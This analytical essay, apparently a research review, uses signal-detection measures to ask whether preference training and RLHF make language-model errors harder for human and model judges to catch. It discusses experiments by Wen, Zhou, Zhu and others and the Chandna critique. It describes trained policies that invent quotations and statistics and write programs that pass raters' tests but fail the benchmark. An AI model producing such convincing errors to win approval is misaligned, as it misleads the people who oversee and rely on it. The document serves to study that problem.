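The rise in F also cannot have come from fixing obvious errors. Before training, the judge approved about 679 of 1,043 wrong answers. To raise F to 0.906 only by correcting answers the judge had rejected, the policy would have had to correct about 294 of them, which would have doubled its accuracy to about 43%. Accuracy did not rise, so the policy must have replaced unconvincing wrong answers with convincing ones. The wrong answers the judge approved after training were tidy in form but had arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than those it had approved before.

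A control run shows that rewarding the judge's approval caused the change. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the correct result and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between approval and accuracy stayed the same.

The effect does not always occur. With a different model, Gemma-3-12B, as both policy and judge, F rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two, although the runs differed only in random seed. Answers got longer in the three affected runs, whereas with Qwen the approved errors got shorter, so length is not a reliable sign of the effect.

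Like the selection calculation above, Zhou's experiment with computer programs involved no training. A smaller Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the judge picked one that it approved of. With only one program per problem to choose from, the judge approved about 47% of the chosen programs, and 27% were correct. With 16, it approved about 88%, and 29% were correct. Selection like this works only if the rule for choosing is related to what convinces the judge. Zhu and colleagues tried several rules for choosing one answer in five, including length, number of steps and the model's confidence. None of these consistently changed how well their raters could tell right answers from wrong.

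Zhou also derives a limit on how far approval can run ahead of accuracy. If a is the policy's accuracy, the judge approves a share aH + (1 − a)F of all answers. Subtracting a gives

approval − accuracy = (1 − a)F − a(1 − H) ≤ 1 − a

A policy that is wrong on 79% of questions can have a gap of up to 79 points, and the gap for Zhou's policy reached 73.5. When the same model could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was 8.6 points. This fits the idea that errors become more convincing mainly where the policy cannot find the right answer. But the error rate limits only the gap, not d′, which can be very low even for a policy that is almost always right if its few errors are persuasive. Even in the accurate condition, the judge approved 54% of the wrong answers after training.

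An even simpler judge is a fixed rule. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a program accepted any numerical answer within a set range around the correct value, and training drove its false-positive rate close to 1. The researchers then halved the range to cover only values on one side of the correct one. The program accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but its false-positive rate again ended close to 1, and the trained model did worse. A judge's F before training is therefore a poor predictor of its F afterwards. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows in theory that a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss the errors its own generator tends to make, so researchers have to measure F on the generator's own errors.

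None of these judges was human, and in the last experiment the researchers planted the judge's flaw themselves. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review of work on faulty checkers, says that almost all the error rates it collected come from fixed sets of outputs. It also says that nobody has directly measured how far such figures understate the exploitable errors that a policy produces in reinforcement learning. Zhou's results come close to such a measurement, but they are from DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

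### Fixing the obvious errors

Training can also lower d′ by making the policy better. Suppose a policy gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. Thirty of the wrong answers contain obvious errors, and raters approve these 10% of the time. The other 20 contain subtle errors, and raters approve these 60% of the time. On average, raters approve 3 answers with obvious errors and 12 with subtle ones, so F is 15/50, or 0.30. With a hit rate of 0.80, d′ is 1.37.

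Training now corrects 25 of the obvious errors and leaves the other 25 wrong answers unchanged, of which 5 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Raters approve an average of 0.5 obvious errors and 12 subtle ones, so F is 12.5/25, or 0.50. If H is still 0.80, d′ falls to 0.84.

Fewer errors got through than before, no answer became more deceptive, and no rater became less careful. For comparison, the last column below shows a policy that leaves its 50 wrong answers uncorrected and makes them more convincing, until raters approve half of them.

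| | Before training | Obvious errors fixed | Errors more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Wrong answers approved | 15 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 27% | 17% | 38% |

The two trained policies have the same H, F and d′, but someone who relies on approved answers is better off than before training with one and much worse off with the other.

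F is an average over kinds of error, in which each kind counts according to its share of the wrong answers:

F = (share obvious × approval of obvious) + (share subtle × approval of subtle)

This gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30 before training and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50 after it. Only the shares changed. A change in the shares doesn't necessarily mean that the policy fixed errors, because replacing an obvious wrong answer with a subtle wrong answer to the same question also changes them. To tell whether the policy fixed errors or made them more convincing, we need the number of wrong answers as well as the shares and approval rates. That number halved in the example but hardly changed in Zhou's experiment.

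There is some evidence that errors people can easily spot are also easier for training to fix, though this need not be so. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) rewarded an image-and-text model only for being correct. By their figures, training removed 58% of its errors on questions where people usually spot the mistake and 36% on questions where they usually miss it. Training can therefore leave a larger share of hard-to-spot errors, which can lower d′ even when nobody has rewarded the policy for looking convincing.

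This also complicates the results from Tulu and OLMo. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation makes all answers more fluent, and that fluent wrong answers contain fewer signs of error. They may be right, but Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 66% to 82% between the two stages. Almost half of its errors disappeared, and those may have been the easiest to spot. Their method partly guards against this. Raters first judged each final answer without its working, and the paper scores the errors they caught at that stage separately from those they missed. The rates in the earlier table weight the two groups equally, so a change in the groups' relative sizes would not affect F, but a change in the mix of errors within either group would.

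### What matching on questions removes

One remedy is to calculate F only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did. This removes the effect of errors that training fixed but keeps the effect of errors that became more convincing. In the example, it leaves the 25 questions that the policy never learned to answer. Their wrong answers are the same before and after, so F is 0.50 both times and the apparent fall in d′ disappears. If the policy had instead made all 50 of its wrong answers more convincing, all 50 questions would remain, and F would still rise from 0.30 to 0.50.

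Matching questions removes only part of the first effect, because a policy does not always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a policy answers one question ten times and gives six obvious wrong answers, two subtle wrong ones and two right ones. After training, it gives the same two subtle wrong answers and eight right ones. If a study takes one answer from each policy, this question stays in the matched set whenever both answers are wrong. The expected approval rate for a wrong answer to this question has risen from 22.5% to 60%, only because the policy stopped making its obvious mistakes. Studies that take a single answer per question cannot detect this.

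The problem may be large in practice. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 15 language models on problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. One checking model rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Matching answers by problem doesn't show whether the stronger model's errors were more convincing to begin with or whether it solved most of these problems on most attempts and failed only in subtle ways.

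Matching also does not correct for changes in H. When a policy learns to solve harder questions, the set of right answers grows to include some that raters may find harder to recognise. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language-model checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy could therefore lower H, and with it d′, just by getting more hard questions right. To rule this out, a study would have to calculate H only on questions that the policy got right both before and after training.

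## What the main experiment with human raters shows

In an experiment presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after preference training. The raters approved far more of the wrong answers the model gave after training than of those it gave before. The paper describes this in one place as a change in the raters and in another as a change in the answers, and its data offer some evidence about which description is right.

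### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four options, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes, so the wrong option was usually tempting. The policy chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and the policy wrote a Python program.

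Both policies were small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Each first learned to imitate example answers and then went through reinforcement learning against a reward. There were three rewards:

- The task-specific reading reward came from a model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study.
- The general reading reward came from a model of the preferences that users express on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies.
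- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the programming experiment used a substitute reward. In a pilot study, raters had mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program. Whether a program passed the two easiest tests predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than the program's actual correctness did (0.49). The policy was therefore learning to pass much the same checks that raters would later make.

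For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork. After a training round of ten items, they dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. The raters they kept had all shown some care, at least at the start.

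Each dataset supplied 250 questions. On 200 of them, the policies from before and after training were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, one was right and the other wrong. The researchers then reweighted the results to represent the full set of questions.

### How far sensitivity fell

| Task and reward | F before and after | Fall in d′ if H did not change | Error rate before and after | Rise in approval |
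|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.62 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.61 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.48 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The error rate is the share of all answers, right and wrong, that raters misjudged. Approval rose in all three comparisons, although the policies' accuracy hardly improved.

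The fall in d′ in the first row is z(0.651) − z(0.410) = 0.39 − (−0.23) = 0.62. A fall of that size would lower the baseline rater's d′ from 1.5 to about 0.9, as in case A of Section 2.

These falls depend on the hit rate, which the text does not give. They are also imprecise, because F covers only the questions that both policies got wrong, about 100 per comparison. If one rater judged each answer, the standard error of each rise in F is about 7 percentage points. The rises are 2.7 to 3.5 times that, so they are unlikely to be sampling error, but their exact size is uncertain.

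The other figures in the table give a rough idea of what happened to H. If a is the policy's accuracy, raters approve aH + (1 − a)F of all answers and misjudge a(1 − H) + (1 − a)F. Subtract the second from the first, and the false positives cancel:

approval − error rate = a(2H − 1)

If accuracy stays the same, the change in H is therefore the change in approval minus the change in the error rate, all divided by 2a. In a critique of the experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) put accuracy with the general reading reward at about 52% before training and 50% after. They measured 35% for the initial programming policy.

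With a at 0.5 for reading and 0.35 for programming, H did not change for programs, rose by about 2 points under the general reward and fell by about 10 points under the task-specific one. The estimated fall in d′ of 0.48 is therefore fair for programs, and the estimate of 0.61 for the general reward may be slightly too high. The estimate of 0.62 for the task-specific reward is too low, because with H near a half, a fall of 10 points would lower d′ by about another 0.25. These corrections are rough, since the approval and error rates cover all the questions and F covers only some of them.

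The error rate of 58.5% deserves more attention than it has had, because it is worse than chance. When half the answers are right, tossing a coin or approving everything gives an error rate of 50%. An error rate of 58.5% means that raters approved wrong answers more often than right ones, by about 17 percentage points, so their d′ was below zero.

Tired or erratic raters alone cannot explain the negative d′, because random error pulls d′ towards 0 but not past it. Careless raters who skipped the passage and trusted the argument could produce a negative d′, but only if the arguments for wrong answers looked better than the arguments for right ones. So unless the result is due to chance, at least part of the change must come from the answers. With 250 questions, and ignoring the reweighting, the 58.5% error rate is about 2.7 standard errors above 50%, so a chance result is unlikely but possible.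 The other two comparisons don't provide this evidence, because their error rates stayed below 50%.

### What stayed the same for both policies

The same pool of raters judged both policies' answers. Wen and colleagues assigned problems to raters at random, did not tell them which policy had produced an answer, and never gave anyone the same question twice. Raters who saw a question twice might have judged the second answer more accurately because they already knew the question.

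The researchers also compared error rates within each rater. Error rates were higher on the trained policy's answers for 71% of raters under the task-specific reading reward, 76% under the general one and 90% for programs. The average increase was statistically significant in all three cases, though only barely for programs (p = 0.049), where there were ten raters. The result therefore did not come from just a few easily misled raters.

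Raters don't seem to have tried less hard with the trained policy's answers either. For programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained policy's output and 540 on the initial policy's, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained policy's output, which were also more varied. On the reading task, raters used the full three minutes for both policies, so the time limit hides any difference in how long they would have liked to spend.

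Calculating F only on questions that both policies got wrong removes the effect of questions that training had fixed, as Section 3 explained. For reading, it also rules out a shift towards more tempting options as the cause of the rise in F. Each reading question has only two options, so two policies that are both wrong must have chosen the same one, and only their arguments for it differ. The rise must therefore come from the arguments or from the raters.

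Matching is weaker for programs because they can be wrong in many ways. Given its reward, the trained policy very likely stopped making some mistakes that a simple test reveals while still making others in the same problem.

The paper doesn't report whether raters judged the two policies' answers in mixed order, and randomly assigning raters to problems doesn't ensure that they did. According to a footnote, the researchers focused on a different set of questions earlier in the study and reweighted later, so the ratings may have come in more than one phase. If the answers were mixed, fatigue or boredom would have affected the ratings of both policies about equally. But if raters judged most of the initial policy's answers first, a decline in their accuracy over time would look like an effect of training. Comparing each rater with themselves would not reveal the problem, because every rater's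 error rate would rise.

I still think a decline over time is unlikely. It would have to add about 20 points to F, in people who had passed a screening test, earned more for correct verdicts and, for programs, were writing more tests than before. Practice should also have helped them. But a mixed order would make this argument unnecessary, and the paper could have settled the matter by stating the order.

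### How the answers changed

The raters' reasons for their verdicts help explain why the later answers were harder to judge. On the reading task, both policies invented evidence, but the initial policy's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. On a question about open-access journals, which are free to read, the initial policy defended the wrong option with general remarks about publishers' finances. The trained policy defended the same option with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including claims of billions of dollars in benefits. A rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

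The initial policy also contradicted itself. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending B, and the rater noticed. After training, the arguments usually defended one option throughout, and their errors were more often a faulty causal step in the middle of an otherwise orderly paragraph. Some quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, an error that is hard to catch in three minutes even for a rater who looks up the quotes.

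The initial policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. In one example, a rater wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all and declared it correct with full confidence, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

That program was still better than the initial policy's attempt, which passed none of them. But in another example, the initial policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and often failed the rater's first test, while the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and all of the rater's. So the programs that fooled raters were not always closer to being correct than the initial policy's.

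Raters also had more trouble reading the trained policy's programs. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. Raters who could not follow the logic relied instead on tests, which the policy had learned to pass. Many also preferred to look first for code that would crash on unusual input, such as code that reads past the end of a list, but the trained policy wrote less code of this kind.

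The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a result they already had, so they cannot show how common each pattern is. The counts of helper functions and paths are better evidence, because they describe the programs and involve no human judgement. The raters also wrote slightly more tests than before and varied them more. This is some evidence against laziness, since lazier raters might have written easier tests, which more wrong programs would pass.

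Raters switched from reading the programs to testing them, which may well have lowered d′. In one sense this is a change in the rater. But the programs caused it, and the same person would presumably go back to reading if the next program were clear, so it counts as an effect of the answers.

### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on actual correctness. The reading policy earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming policy only for passing every unit test. Raters judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. F rose much less than it had with the three imperfect rewards, although the text does not give the figures.

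On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so the policy got no extra reward for writing better arguments. Raters often found the arguments unconvincing and answered "not sure", which counts as a rejection. On the programming task, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

F rose less here than in the main experiment, so the size of the rise depends on what the training rewarded, not just on whether the policy had been through reinforcement learning. The comparison may also be evidence against the raters getting steadily worse over time. It was an addition to the main study, and if raters judged these answers last, a steady decline would have made F high here too. The paper doesn't give the rating order, so this argument is only suggestive.

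### Two descriptions of one result

The paper presents its main results as numbered findings. The headings of two of them describe the change in different ways.

| Heading | Figure it rests on | What has changed, read literally | Prediction if the same raters return to the initial policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "RLHF weakens humans' ability to evaluate" | Error rate on all answers | The raters | They do worse than before |
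| "RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing to humans" | F where both policies were wrong | The answers | They do as well as before |

Wen and colleagues did not report the experiment described in the last column. But if their raters judged the two policies' answers in mixed order, their data already contain something close to it. The raters would have been judging the initial policy's answers throughout the study, at the lower error rates in the table, while making more errors on the trained policy's answers. A loss of ability would not explain this difference, because the ability would not return each time an easier item came up.

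The figure behind the first heading is also the weaker of the two, because it has the same weaknesses as percent correct (Section 1) and in two of the three comparisons it was moving toward 50%, the level of guessing. The other figure, F on matched questions, at least compares wrong answers with wrong answers.

The researchers probably didn't mean the first heading literally. They checked whether poor recruits or reduced effort could explain the result and concluded that neither did, which would make little sense if they thought the raters themselves had deteriorated. The introduction says that the subjects "become worse at evaluating LM's outputs", while the abstract correctly says that RLHF "makes the model harder to evaluate". But someone who reads only the first heading could easily conclude that exposure to a trained model damages people's judgement, which nothing in the experiment supports.

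### Does ordinary preference training produce such answers?

Chandna and colleagues published their critique in the blog track of ICLR 2026. They had planned to build on the experiment, and while rerunning its code they noticed that their trained reading policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The initial policy Wen's team released already chose B in 88.5% of cases. These results led them to check the text the models had been given.

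Chandna and colleagues found two problems. First, the training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the policy received it. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged the shortened one insufficient to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Second, the reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could not check quotations against the passage. Under these conditions, a policy can hardly learn to be right, and it is not penalized for inventing a statistic.

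The critique says the paper mentions neither point. That is slightly unfair about the reward model, since an appendix table lists its inputs and the passage is not among them. But the paper never discusses the omission, and it describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reading reward and gave both models the full passage. They used a newer policy, Llama-3.1-8B, because Llama 2 cannot take in such long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

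The new policy and instructions might also have helped, so they ran another version that kept these changes but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this version it did not. The new policy or its instructions had removed that effect, and they did not have the computing time to find out which.

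The critique offers less evidence on programming. It reports that the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. It does not include a training run with these problems corrected. The critique therefore weakens the rise in F from 29.6% to 47.9% less than any other part of the original result.

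The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional. They had withheld the passage to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, as in earlier studies of human oversight, and they noted that widely used training software often shortens inputs. They also said they had never prompted the policy to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, though they accepted that people could disagree about where unintended deception begins. The critics replied that the judges in the earlier oversight studies had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

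I think the critics are right that the training was unusual, because a developer who found that the reward model had no access to the text in question would fix the problem. The critics don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. They doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in a normal pipeline, and they expect that the reported effect is inflated.

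None of this changes the human results, because the raters had the full passage on their screens, whatever the policy and the reward model had seen, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. If anything, their discovery helps to explain those results. A policy that picks the same letter almost every time is right or wrong by luck, and it argues for its choice in the same way in both cases. Its argument therefore gives raters little help in telling right from wrong, and they have to rely on the passage. We might expect error rates near or above 50% from people who have three minutes to search 5,000 tokens. The policies whose answers the raters saw may have been less extreme than the ones in Chandna and colleagues' runs, but the discovery is still a reason to look for the cause of the fall in d′ in the answers rather than in the raters.

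The policy from the corrected run was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has asked people to judge those errors. They could be as easy to spot as the errors made before training, or they could be harder, either because the reward still favoured persuasive arguments or because training had removed the easy errors first.

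## Whether the errors are harder for other judges too

The raters in the main experiment had only a few minutes for each answer. A judge with several hours and better tools might have caught the errors made after training as easily as the earlier ones, or those errors might have been harder for everyone. The raters' d′ falls in both cases, but extra time and tools would help much more in the first.

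In one pair of wrong programs from Section 4, the trained policy's program passed all of the rater's tests, although it passed fewer tests in the full suite than the initial policy's program (26.8% against 58.3%). A judge who drew four of the benchmark's tests at random would see the initial policy's program pass all four about 12% of the time (0.583⁴), and the trained policy's about 0.5% of the time (0.268⁴). The trained policy's error is therefore harder for the rater to catch but easier for this judge.

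### Comparing raters with a reference judge

Researchers who study vision and hearing compare a person's d′ with that of a second judge on the same items. The method goes back to a 1958 article by Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall, "Definitions of d′ and η as psychophysical measures". Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009), in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, write that it has survived essentially unchanged in principle. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for efficiency:

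η = (rater's d′ / reference judge's d′)²

*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* gives the formula in this form, with an ideal observer, a theoretical judge that performs as well as the task allows, as the reference. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* instead divides the signal energy an ideal observer needs to reach a given d′ by the energy a person needs. The two definitions agree because the ideal observer's d′ grows with the square root of the energy. If a person has half the ideal d′, the ideal observer could match that person with a quarter of the energy, so η is 0.25 by either definition.

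The square also makes η easy to interpret. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* describes η as the fraction of the task-relevant information that an observer uses. Suppose an answer contains many independent, equally useful clues. A judge's d′ grows with the square root of the number of clues the judge combines, so a judge who uses a quarter of the clues has half the d′ of a judge who uses them all.

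Nobody can calculate the ideal d′ for an argument about a long passage. For model answers, researchers have to use a reference judge whose ability stays constant or comes close to the best possible, such as a frozen language model or experts with no time limit. The reference also has to make some mistakes, so a full test suite is a poor one, even though it can show that a program contains evidence of its error. If the suite supplies the gold labels, it never disagrees with them, so its d′ is infinite and η is 0 both before and after training.

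Suppose the raters' d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.9 and the reference judge starts at 3.0.

| Reference judge | Raters' d′ | Reference d′ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses nothing | 1.5 → 0.9 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Loses in proportion | 1.5 → 0.9 | 3.0 → 1.8 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

In the first row, the answers still contain as much evidence as before, at least for the reference judge, but the raters pick up less of it. In the second row, the evidence has become weaker for both the judge and the raters.

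The second result depends on the choice of reference. Suppose the reference is a language model that, like hurried raters, scores confident quotations as accurate. If a policy learns to invent quotations, the model and the raters would both lose sensitivity. Efficiency would stay at 0.25, even though a judge who looked up the quotations would lose no sensitivity.

### Why unchanged raters can lose efficiency

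Concluding from the first row that the raters got worse requires assuming that they use the same cues as the reference judge. The reference judge did as well as before on the same answers, so the evidence must have been there, but it may have been in cues that the raters don't use.

Suppose the raters look only for contradictions in an answer, while the reference judge also recalculates the results. If the two cues are independent and the judge combines them optimally, the squares of their d′ values add. Before training, contradictions give a d′ of 1.5 and recalculation gives 2.6, so the reference judge's d′ is √(1.5² + 2.6²), or about 3.0. Training then removes many of the contradictions from wrong answers. The raters read exactly as they did before, but their d′ falls to 0.9, while the reference judge's falls only to √(0.9² + 2.6²), or about 2.75. Efficiency drops from 0.25 to 0.11 because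 the raters' only cue now separates correct from wrong answers less well.

Unchanged observers can lose efficiency even when there is only one cue, because a person's d′ falls faster than an ideal observer's as a signal weakens. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* reports that the ideal d′ is proportional to the signal's energy to the power 0.5, while the power is about 1 for human hearing and 1.4 for human vision. An observer with an efficiency of 100% at a d′ of 3 would therefore have an efficiency of only 33% at a d′ of 1 in hearing, and 24% in vision. Similarly, a listener with an efficiency of 25% at a d′ of 1.5 would have 15% at a d′ of 0.9. Nobody has measured such a curve for people checking model answers, so weaker evidence alone may explain a moderate fall in their efficiency, η.

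### Fifteen models check one another

Language models are convenient reference judges because researchers can freeze their weights. In the study of checkers mentioned in Section 3, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. For each question, the checkers judged eight of every model's 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible. They wrote out their reasoning before each verdict and were not told the correct answer.

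The checkers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, the rates used in Section 3, so F rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every checker. Most checkers accepted more than 70% of right answers, and this share rose towards 100% as the models writing them got stronger.

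The rise in F adds 1.42 to z(F), but d′ need not have fallen that far, because H rose too. For example, if H had risen from 0.90 to 0.98, d′ would have fallen by 0.65. H would have had to rise from 0.90 to about 0.997 to cancel the whole effect. Any d′ from these data is rough, because the acceptance rates cover a different set of questions, those that every model got right at least once.

Since the checkers' weights never changed, the difference must come from the answers. The trend also appeared with two other sets of instructions, with a checker of 235 billion parameters, and with two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Harder questions alone do not explain the trend, because for the ordinary checkers, question difficulty strongly affected how many right answers they accepted but had no clear effect on how many wrong ones they rejected.

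To find out what made some errors easier to catch, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for three kinds of surface error in 98,782 wrong answers: contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and a missing final answer. These errors were less common in wrong answers from more capable models. One problem was to find the probability of an even sum when two people each pick one of the first six primes. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The checker rejected this answer. Stronger models more often overlooked a case early on and then reasoned consistently to the wrong result.

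The surface errors therefore behave like the contradictions in the two-cue example. However, GPT-4.1-mini may miss slips in fluent answers, which would exaggerate the trend. The analysis also compares models rather than individual answers, so it does not show that the checkers rejected particular answers because of these slips.

A better judge does not remove the problem. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both rejected fewer errors when the answers came from stronger models, so GPT-4o's advantage shrank. If we treat GPT-4o as the reference judge and Qwen2.5-7B as the rater, this looks more like the second row of the earlier table than the first.

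But fifteen language models are not a sample of all possible judges. They often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. On problems labelled "hard", 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. If a checker makes the same mistake as the model it is checking, their results match and it approves the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues describe an extreme case with three-option questions that a checker always gets wrong. It rejects every right answer and approves about half of the wrong ones, which gives it a d′ below zero. A judge with the answer key would find all these errors equally easy to catch.

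The experiment also provides little evidence about preference training. The fifteen models differ in size, training data and general ability, and all had already learned to follow instructions.

### When a lower score reflects leniency

Zhu and colleagues also found that raters missed more of the errors made by stronger models, but a change in sensitivity often doesn't explain this in their data. They followed Tulu and OLMo through training (Section 3) and also had the same three raters, all cheaper models from large developers, judge seven finished models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks.

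Their measure, v_bal, sorts responses into four groups: right or wrong answers that the rater judged correctly or incorrectly without the working. It is the average, across the four groups, of the share judged correctly with the working. Chance level is 0.5. If H and F weight the groups equally, as in Section 3, then

v_bal = ½ + ½(H − F)

So v_bal equals the share of answers the rater would judge correctly if half were right and half were wrong. It depends on the rater's threshold, as percent correct does (Section 1), but not on how often the model is right.

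Zhu and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models tend to have the lowest v_bal, and that most of the loss comes from wrong answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, OLMo2-7B was right 56% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.654, with an H of 0.65 and an F of 0.34. DeepSeek-V3 was right 83% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.563, with an H of 0.96 and an F of 0.84. The formulas in Section 1 give a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo and 0.81 for DeepSeek, and a c of 0.02 for OLMo and −1.39 for DeepSeek. The raters told right answers from wrong ones about equally well for both models, but they found DeepSeek's answers more convincing, whether right or wrong.

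Applying the same conversion to all seven models gives the d′ values below. A value in parentheses is based on fewer than ten questions the model got wrong.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 | (1.0) | (0.2) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
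| DeepSeek-V3 | (0.9) | (1.1) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama4-Maverick | (1.2) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Grok-4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The paper calls the last four models "frontier", though the Qwen3 in its list of model names is the 8-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, d′ is lower for the other three frontier models than for the small models. On MMLU only Grok-4 stands out, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, d′ shows no sign of falling. On the competition problems of MATH500, Llama4-Maverick has the highest d′ and v_bal. The low values on GSM8K are weaker evidence than they look, because Qwen3 got only about four of those 200 questions wrong.

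If d′ has stayed the same, a rater can recover the lost v_bal by demanding more evidence before approving an answer, but if d′ has fallen, no threshold restores the earlier performance. However, the table assumes equal variances, and unequal variances could hide or create a difference between models with criteria as far apart as OLMo's and DeepSeek's.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the working while keeping each final answer. In one test, a model told to keep every reasoning step rewrote the three small models' answers more concisely. On GSM8K, v_bal fell by 0.06 to 0.08 for all three models. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without the working, the share they caught with it fell by 10 to 19 percentage points. Since the final answers were the same, the presentation alone had made some errors harder to catch.

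In another test, the rewriting model compared each answer with other attempts at the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised v_bal on GSM8K by 0.03 to 0.08. For factual questions, comparing attempts did not help consistently, but notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. With better evidence, the raters could therefore catch more errors without any improvement in their own ability.

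### Whether models and people miss the same errors

All these judges were language models, and people may find different errors hard. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English. The students judged answers from a set of 40 answers to MATH500 problems, half of which were correct. Each student judged eight answers with working and eight without, in alternating order, and had up to four minutes per answer without paper or a calculator.

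The students were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference is well within sampling error, though Zhu and colleagues take it as a sign that explanations can slightly hurt. The language models were right 84.8% of the time when they saw the working.

Cohen's κ between students and models was 0.50 when both saw the working, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues treat this result as support for using models in place of human raters. However, two judges who are both usually right will often agree, even if they misjudge different answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, students and models would give the same verdict about 0.848 × 0.809 + 0.152 × 0.191 = 71.5% of the time. Since half the answers were right, chance agreement is about 50%, so κ would be about 0.43.

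The actual κ is only a little higher than unrelated mistakes would produce. For answers that showed no working, when the models could reason before their verdict, unrelated mistakes would give a κ of about 0.47, and the study found 0.48. The study therefore offers little evidence that the same answers mislead people and models. When a model's d′ falls on a new set of answers, people's d′ may fall by a different amount or not at all.

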